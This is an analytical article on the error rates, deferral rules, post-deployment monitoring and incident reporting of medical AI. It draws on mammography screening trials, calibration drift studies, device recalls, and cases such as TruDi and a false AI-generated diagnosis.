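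The proportion of patients who have the disease can also matter. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to study how radiologists respond when half of the mammograms show cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, standard reading found cancer in five of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half of the images may treat an alarm differently from one who expects it in one of 200.

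Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Real responsibility might make them more careful, and in a clinic they could examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague. But according to an editorial on Jabbour's experiment, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope, time pressure is likely to make automation bias worse.

Trials with real patients measure the balance of help and harm directly. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients in which software pointed out possible growths during the examination. Doctors found adenomas, which can develop into cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. This result includes the effect of errors the software made in normal use, but it does not show how often doctors accepted a wrong suggestion. It also comes from a task in which the doctor can check the marked spot immediately.

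When doctors can check a model's output only against the patient's later outcome, they may not learn from experience to recognise its errors. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified patients with an invented disease as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the patients the AI had classified as highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors still did not notice that the AI's classification was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may be weaker in real care, particularly in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment.

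## Trials and simulations of handing uncertain cases to clinicians

In most of those experiments, clinicians handled every case. Deferral, the main practical use of an uncertainty estimate, leaves cases with low uncertainty to the model and passes the rest to a clinician. The best point on the curve of error rate against the share of cases the model answers depends on the cost of a review and the harm of an error.

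### Chow's rule

Let q be the probability that the model's answer for one patient is wrong, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. Accepting the model's answer costs qE on average, and a review costs R. The hospital should therefore hand over the case when

qE > R, which is the same as q > R/E

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the hospital should hand over every case with more than a 20% chance of error. The exact probability matters only near that threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a model with 88% confidence and one with 96% confidence would both keep the case.

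Under the rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), a model should hand over a case when the expected loss from its answer is at least the cost of review, whatever loss is used. In cancer screening, a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, so the two errors need different losses. Let p be a woman's probability of cancer, M the loss from a missed cancer, F the loss from a needless recall and R the cost of review. The model should clear her if pM < R, recall her if (1 − p)F < R, and otherwise pass her mammogram to a radiologist.

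Suppose one reading costs 1 unit, a needless recall 20 and a missed cancer 1,000. The model then clears women with a risk below 0.1% and recalls those with a risk above 95%. For an invented programme with 100,000 women, the costs are:

| Risk | Women | Cancers | Cost of clearing all | Cost of recalling all | Cost of reading all | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 60,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 1,199,760 | 60,000 | clear |
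| 0.5% | 35,000 | 175 | 175,000 | 696,500 | 35,000 | read |
| 5% | 4,900 | 245 | 245,000 | 93,100 | 4,900 | read |
| 97% | 100 | 97 | 97,000 | 60 | 100 | recall |

The choices with the lowest total come to about 52,000 units, including the harm from 12 missed cancers. Reading every mammogram would come to 100,000 units. The result depends on the values chosen. If a missed cancer counted as 10,000 units, radiologists should read the first group's mammograms too.

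### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose the model's log-odds are twice as far from zero as they should be, an error that temperature scaling with T = 2 corrects. Its predicted odds are then the square of the true odds. A true risk of 0.5% (odds of 1 to 199) becomes a predicted risk of 0.0025% (odds of 1 to 39,601).

The model now clears all 35,000 women in the second group. Its AUROC stays the same, but it misses 187 cancers instead of 12, and the total cost rises to about 192,000 units, nearly twice the cost of reading everything.

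*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities are substantially wrong, and that they proposed a separate threshold for each class. A hospital can also choose thresholds directly from past results, as both main simulations below did. Kompa and colleagues note that a developer can set a performance target instead of a penalty for abstaining, and that a rule for one can be converted into a rule for the other.

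### CoDoC

Clinicians make mistakes too. If the clinician would be wrong about this patient with probability h, a review costs R + hE, and the hospital should hand over the case only when

q − h > R/E

If the model and the radiologist would each misread a blurred image 20% of the time, the image should stay with the model, even when the model's uncertainty is high.

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, estimates this difference from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, so it works with a commercial model that only its maker can modify. At each score, it estimates whether the clinician or the model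 does better, given a chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity, and defers if the clinician does. Because cancers are rare, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In normal practice, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

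| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with one radiologist, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When CoDoC was tuned for specificity and deferred cases were double-read, it reduced the workload from 2.1 to 0.7 readings per woman. The false positive rate among women without cancer fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, a drop of about a fifth, although the paper's abstract gives 25%.

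The version tuned for sensitivity found about 14 more cancers than double reading but recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity non-inferior because they allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, which is a lot in screening. They also describe CoDoC with one radiologist as more accurate than double reading, using 15% of one reader's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, so it found about 13 fewer cancers.

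In an American dataset, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, CoDoC used a different model. It raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with about half the readings. Its sensitivity equalled the radiologists' 96.7%, but the test set had only about 30 cancers, so the 95% interval runs from about 83% to nearly 100%.

CoDoC also chose between radiologists and each of five commercial models in tuberculosis screening, using chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the models. For the two best models, it did no better than the model alone. The researchers then trained the deferral rule for these two models on the test cases themselves, allowing up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral. Even this barely helped, because radiologists were too rarely right where the models were wrong. No rule based only on these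 models' scores could therefore have done much better.

### Reading alone only when certain

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. In the simulated programme, a model gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty is low, the model clears or recalls the woman without a radiologist. If it is high, two radiologists read the mammogram.

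The data came from 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. They included 332 cancers that radiologists found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. The researchers chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on data from the other half.

In *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, the model decided 38% of the examinations alone, which reduced the radiologists' reading to 61.9% of the usual amount. For every 1,000 women, hybrid reading would have recalled 23.6 and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under double reading. The model alone would have recalled 52.8. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations where its predictions were certain and 0.87 on the others.

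RSNA shows the only cancer found at screening that the model would have confidently cleared, an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman. The first of the two radiologists had also seen nothing suspicious. But RSNA also gives the model a sensitivity of 85.4% on the examinations it was certain about, compared with 88.9% for double reading. With roughly 77 cancers in that group, the gap would be nearly three cancers, which does not quite agree with the model clearing only one.

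The uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's average probability for the most suspicious region of the image. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50%, so "uncertain" here means a probability near that value. A result would still count as certain if the model confidently missed an unusual tumour.

A simpler rule ignores uncertainty and leaves the lowest-risk mammograms unread. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated this on 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which a model had scored from 1 to 10. Leaving scores of 1 to 5 unread halved the reading and lowered the share of women with a cancer found at screening from 0.61% to 0.60%, or about 12 fewer cancers. Leaving scores of 1 to 9 unread lowered the share to 0.53%, or about 98 fewer cancers than when every examination was read. The Norwegian and Dutch simulations used different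 women and thresholds, so comparing them cannot show whether an uncertainty score works better than a risk score.

In other tasks, using uncertainty has reduced the number of cases handed over. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two methods for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96, but the method that used uncertainty deferred 36% of patients, while the other deferred 69%.

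### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start and, for scores of 8 or more, turned on marks around suspicious areas at the end of their reading.

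Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines the two papers:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
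| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would otherwise not have been diagnosed before the next round. Some may be dangerous tumours found early, and others may never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, so the rise may overstate the benefit to patients. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is somewhat reassuring.

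### A risk score or an uncertainty

MASAI tested a risk score, not a calibrated uncertainty. The manufacturer had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each of the ten scores. A score of 10 therefore means that a mammogram ranks among the most suspicious, but it does not give the probability of cancer or the uncertainty of the estimate. In the trial, only 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, rather than the intended tenth.

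High risk and doubt often coincide in screening. Even if all 338 cancers had been among the 3,800 mammograms with a score of 10, the average risk there would have been 9%. For most women, a higher risk is therefore also closer to 50%, where a yes-or-no answer is most uncertain. The two differ for obvious tumours and for images unlike those the model has learned from:

| Mammogram | Risk score | Estimate | Readers in MASAI | Readers under ideal deferral on uncertainty |
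|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, nothing suspicious | low | firm | one | none |
| Unusual anatomy, nothing flagged | low | doubtful | one | two |
| Faint, ambiguous spots | high | doubtful | two | two |
| Obvious tumour | high | firm | two | none before recall |

MASAI also never let the software clear a woman alone, so it gives no direct evidence on whether that is safe. It tested the score, the marks and the allocation of readers together. The researchers showed radiologists the score, hoping they would recall fewer healthy women when the risk was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. The additional cancers detected could be due to radiologists seeing the score or the marks, rather than to sending the right mammograms to a second reader.

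### Other prospective studies

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, came closer to deferring cases based on the software's confidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tagged clearly unsuspicious mammograms as normal, warned radiologists who were about to clear a highly suspicious one, and left the rest untagged. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

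*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* describes GEMINI, a British study in which radiologists first reached their usual decision without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it. This extra review can catch human errors, but a cancer that both the radiologists and the AI miss does not receive it.

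None of these three studies used a separate uncertainty estimate to decide which cases to hand to clinicians. Verboom, whose simulation did, said in 2025 that the next step should ideally be a prospective trial.

### Clinicians left with the hard cases

Simulations reuse readings that radiologists made when difficult and easy mammograms were mixed. With deferral, radiologists would see mostly difficult ones. In the hypothetical programme above, 1.1% of the women whose mammograms they read would have cancer, compared with 0.5% of all women. This higher rate could change how readily radiologists recall women.

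The cases a model defers are also harder for people. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the Dutch data, radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations where the model was uncertain. A hospital that assumed average human accuracy on deferred cases would therefore expect too few mistakes. CoDoC partly avoids this by estimating the clinician's accuracy at each score, but its estimates cannot account for later fatigue or changes in habits. In MASAI, radiologists worked with an altered mix of cases and the false positive rate hardly changed, though they still read all the easy mammograms.

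Deferral also reduces reading time by less than it reduces the number of readings. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each mammogram tagged as normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. The tagged mammograms made up 59% of the total, but leaving them unread would save only about 46% of reading time.

### Confident errors

A more serious objection is that nobody reviews the cases in which the model is confident but wrong. If it clears a woman who has cancer, her doctors may learn of the mistake only when she develops symptoms.

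PRAIM gives some idea of how common such errors are, because radiologists read the mammograms that the software tagged as normal. They found 45 cancers among these 262,055 mammograms, or about one in 5,800. The rate was one in 4,300 in the control group, where radiologists could not see the tags, and one in 7,700 in the AI group. The difference could be due to automation bias, if the tag made radiologists less watchful, or to their choice of which mammograms to read with the software. Neither rate includes cancers that the radiologists also missed.

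Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving all the tagged mammograms unread and found that the cancer detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, though a new hospital might not get the same result.

### Random checks of confident cases

A hospital can measure how often its model misses cancer in the cases it clears by having radiologists read a random sample of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 checks with no missed cancers, by the 3/n rule.

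Requiring zero misses is strict. If the true rate were one in 5,800, as among PRAIM's tagged mammograms, the hospital would still find at least one cancer in 3,000 checks about 40% of the time. It can allow a few misses if it checks more cases, but it must choose one row of this table in advance:

| Misses allowed | Checks needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is one in 5,800 |
|---|---|---|
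| 0 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 80% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 90% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 95% |

In the invented programme, 0.1% is also the rate above which clearing women without a reading costs more than reading their mammograms. The 3,000 checks would use only 5% of the 60,000 readings saved. But 0.1% is a loose limit for a large programme, since it would allow 60 missed cancers among the 60,000 women. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% would take 15,000 checks without a miss.

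These numbers are correct only if the checks find every cancer. If radiologists find only two thirds of the cancers that the model missed, the hospital needs 4,500 checks instead of 3,000. The radiologists should not know which mammograms the model has cleared, so the hospital should mix the checks with other cases. The hospital can also follow the cleared women through a cancer registry, which takes years but finds cancers that the checks miss.

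The bound applies only to the average. If 2% of the cleared women have breast implants, 3,000 random checks include about 60 of them. Even if the checks find no misses among those 60, the model could still be missing cancer in 5% of women with implants. A hospital that suspects a problem in a particular group has to sample that group separately.

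## Monitoring and reports of harm from systems in use

Random checks measure a model's error only for the period when the hospital makes them. Patients, tests and treatments keep changing, so predictions can get worse even if the software stays the same.

### Drift in calibration

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a study of its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

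| | Average predicted risk | Observed mortality | Predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 without a systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing overestimate of risk. Predicted risk probably rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Meanwhile actual mortality fell, and better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare are a likely reason. If the model overestimated every patient's risk by the same factor, a predicted risk of 10% meant a true risk of about 7% at the start and less than 4% at the end.

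More complex models drift too. Van Calster and colleagues also describe several models for predicting kidney injury, including a logistic regression and a neural network, built on data from patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003. By 2012 the share of patients with the injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUROCs stayed around 0.75.

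The remedy depends on what has changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, which uses a Silesian intensive care registry from 2010 to 2020, defines level drift as a change in overall risk that leaves the relative weights of the predictors the same. A new intercept corrects this. In structural drift the weights change, and the model needs refitting. In the registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between the earlier and later years, but the model's calibration slope stayed near 1 and only its intercept moved, partly because the changes offset one another.

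A single hospital may take years to notice drift. At a hospital doing 500 heart operations a year, EuroSCORE would have predicted 28 deaths at the start of the period, and about 20 patients would have died. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, a count that low would occur in about 7% of years. By the end of the period, EuroSCORE would have predicted 38 deaths and 14 patients would have died, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

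### Outcomes that come late or never

Predictions of death after heart surgery are easy to check because the hospital soon learns who has died. A prediction of ten-year cardiovascular risk takes ten years to check, and by then treatment has changed. Other outcomes are never recorded, for instance when a model clears a patient and nobody orders the test that would have found the disease. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies delayed, costly or missing labels, the outcomes needed to check predictions, as the main obstacle to measuring performance in use.

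Successful alarms can look like errors, the same problem that effective statins create for a cardiovascular risk model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If treatment prevents the low blood pressure, the record shows a false alarm.

Suppose a model flags 150 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the 1,000 would deteriorate if nobody saw the alarms. Treatment prevents 40 of the 60 events among the flagged patients:

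| | If nobody saw the alarms | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Events among 150 flagged patients | 60 | 20 |
| Events among 850 other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 33% |
| Specificity | 90% | 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 13% |

The model is as good as before and has spared 40 patients, but a hospital that trusted its records might switch the model off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports distortions of this size in simulations. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, in relative terms measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and measured positive predictive value about 65% too low.

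Running a model silently, as Tufts did with Epic's sepsis model, avoids the problem only until clinicians see the alarms. After that, a hospital could withhold alarms for a random group of patients. In the example, a group of 1,000 would have 100 events and give a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 50% to 69%. But 40 patients in the group would deteriorate when an alarm could have prevented it, so withholding alarms becomes hard to justify once they are known to work.

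Ansari and colleagues instead correct the records with an estimate of how many events the model prevented. Let c be that number as a share of all patients. Then

corrected positive predictive value = observed value + c / share flagged

corrected sensitivity = 1 − (share of all patients with a missed event) / (observed event rate + c)

With c = 0.04, these give 0.13 + 0.04/0.15 = 40% and 1 − 0.04/(0.06 + 0.04) = 60%, the true values. The hospital has to calculate c from the treatment's effect and the number of additional patients who receive it. If it used c = 0.02, it would get 27% and 50%.

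The correction assumes that the model influences care only through its alarms and that the estimate of the treatment's effect accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. No data can fully confirm the second assumption. The method also allows only one prediction per patient or stay, so it does not yet suit a sepsis model that produces a new score several times an hour.

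### Harmful predictions that come true

Acting on a prediction can also make the prediction look better while patients do worse. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that has given palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it now reserves the therapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the effect on six-month survival could be:

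| Tumour | Patients | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUROC rises even though a hundred more patients die. A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. Recalibrating the model would then make its predictions match the harmful outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate the same cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, a model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and doctors withhold ECMO because the chance is below 10%. The patients die, and the model predicts a 0% chance after it is retrained.

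Stable calibration can also be a bad sign. If a model's predictions match the event rate for every kind of patient both before and after doctors start using it, then using it has not changed the event rate for any kind of patient. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. This holds only for the strictest kind of calibration, because gains and losses can cancel out in broader groups.

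A hospital cannot judge a model's benefit from its accuracy alone. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not, and compare how patients fare. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they end.

### Monitoring with few labels

The easiest form of monitoring compares new patients' data with the data used to build the model. It can reveal a new scanner or an older population within days, but it may flag harmless changes and would miss a new treatment that halved mortality among otherwise identical patients. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that American and European regulators encourage monitoring but don't specify how to detect a drop in performance.

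*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, a method that checks for disagreement between plausible models. It is meant to ignore changes in the data that do not affect performance. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and like a deep ensemble, it misses mistakes that all the models share.

The confidence-based method of Li and colleagues also estimates the size of the error, but it assumes that its correction still holds for new patients. It needed only about 60 labelled cases per class from the original data to give stable estimates. It was less reliable for positive predictive value than for sensitivity, which is a drawback where false alarms lead to biopsies.

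The estimate depends much less on these assumptions if clinicians check a few of the results. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops a way to combine such checks with a second model's judgements. Suppose an AI tool has written 10,000 summaries and a second model marks 12% of them as wrong. Doctors check a random 200 and find errors in 16. The second model marked 22 of the same 200 as wrong, so it overestimates the error rate by 6/200, or 3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

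If the doctors and the second model disagreed about ten of the 200 summaries, the 95% interval would be about 6% to 12%. The doctors' checks alone would give an estimate of 8%, with an interval of about 4% to 12%, and matching the narrower interval would take about 290 checks. The doctors' checks correct the second model's bias, so it does not have to be accurate, but a poor model saves little work.

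### The TruDi navigation system

Hospitals that do not monitor a model may learn of its errors only when something goes wrong. TruDi is a navigation system that surgeons use to track their instruments during sinus operations. In 2021, the company Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on the market for about three years. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, describes what happened afterwards.

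Before the change, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly occurred after the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients who had strokes have sued, and one lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury.

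Reports about TruDi rose from about three a year to about 25, but the cause of the increase has not been established. If surgeons used the system eight times as often, the risk per operation might not have changed. It is also unclear whether the AI contributed to the alleged errors. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points chosen by the surgeon, whereas most of the injury reports concern the position of the instruments.

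Surgeons would have needed an estimate of how many millimetres the displayed position could be off for that patient at that moment. A wide margin of error near the carotid artery could have prompted a surgeon to stop and check. This would have helped only if the position was wrong and the margin reflected the fault. A system that computes its margin as if everything were working could show 2 mm when the true error is 10 mm.

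### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. His medical records, which the magazine *Fortune* reviewed, contained a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, drugs with doses, and chest pain likely due to heart disease, and gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The man had actually gone to hospital with tonsillitis.

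The false entry is well documented. An NHS representative told Nolan that a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and begun to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. The invitation presumably resulted from the false entry. A nurse questioned the diagnosis the day after the man opened the letter, and he said he was worried only briefly.

Nothing in the summary showed which statements the source document did not support. According to the NHS account, the reviewer had already found the errors, so such a warning would have added little at the review. A marker that stayed in the record until someone confirmed the diagnosis might have stopped the invitation, as might a simple check that the hospital existed.

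Annie is registered in Britain as a low-risk device, a category in which a clinician has to review every output. The relevant error rate is therefore the rate after review. A practice could estimate it by comparing 300 filed summaries with the original letters. If none contained a false diagnosis, the rate would be below about 1% by the 3/n rule.

### A poisoning after advice from ChatGPT

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an abridged case report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk in the AI Incident Database, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, he arrived at an emergency department three months later with paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, a form of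 poisoning common in the early 20th century.

Doctors established that the man had bromide poisoning and identified its source. It is less certain what ChatGPT told him, because the doctors could not verify the conversation, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*.

ChatGPT's developer had published no error rate for this kind of dietary advice, and a confidence figure might not have protected him. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses outside the diet, such as cleaning. If the model answered a general question about substitutes, its answer could have been correct and its confidence high, but bromide would still have been dangerous to eat. Asking what the substitute was for would have helped more.

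OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates patient safety, warns in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that these chatbots are not regulated as medical devices or validated for health care.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give a broader view than single cases. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-authorised devices against the agency's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall, so one fault could count several times.

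Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation, about twice the share for all devices that took the 510(k) route. But only 3.4% of the 950 AI devices had a recall in their first year.

Many of these devices had no clinical measurement of error before sale. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as the type of company and the medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also found more recalls among devices without a clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). But in its adjusted model, a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and both intervals ran from below 2% to above 12%.

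Testing before sale would probably have caught some of the diagnostic errors, but neither study can show how many. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used a device, or failed to use it as intended, were among the most often reported for recalled products. Testing the algorithm on stored images would miss these problems.

A recall also does not necessarily mean that anyone was injured, since it may correct a fault before it causes harm. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. Such updates may be one reason why only 2.1% of the standalone software in Ren's study had a recall, compared with 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device.

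### Why reports do not give a rate

To calculate a rate of harm, someone has to know how many harmful errors occurred and how often clinicians used the system. Incident reports provide neither number. Suppose a regulator has 100 reports about a surgical system, each describing a different real error:

| Operations | Share of errors reported | Actual errors | Errors per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
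| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 1% |
| 200,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | 100% | 100 | 0.05% |

The same 100 reports are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 200. Real reports are even less reliable, because the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident, and some turn out not to involve a device error. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one.

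Many reports about AI devices may have nothing to do with AI. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. But a clinician may not know that an algorithm contributed to a mistake, and so may not mention the algorithm in a report.

A lack of reported harm is equally hard to interpret. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025), a review of models for chronic disease, found no study that reported an adverse event directly attributable to a model's use, but the studies had not looked for such harm systematically.

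### ECRI's reporting scheme

In August 2026, ECRI opened its reporting network to errors made by AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Clinicians and hospitals can report these errors confidentially and for free, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI notes that health care has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often these reach patients.

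ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These are shares of respondents, so they do not measure how often outputs were wrong. The high proportion who were unsure suggests that many organisations would struggle to report errors even if they wanted to.

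The scheme could reveal faults that no single hospital sees often enough to recognise. If five hospitals each report one summary with the same invented address, ECRI can identify a pattern where each hospital would see only an isolated error. Its investigations could also distinguish software faults from mistakes in using the software, which is often impossible from the FDA's reports.

Reports of harm will miss errors that nobody notices, and experiments with planted errors suggest there could be many. The reports also won't show how often clinicians used each tool, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Hospitals can measure that rate themselves. If ECRI warns that a note-writing tool confuses two drug names, a hospital can draw a random sample of its own notes that mention either drug, compare them with recordings of the consultations, and count how often the tool got the name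 wrong.
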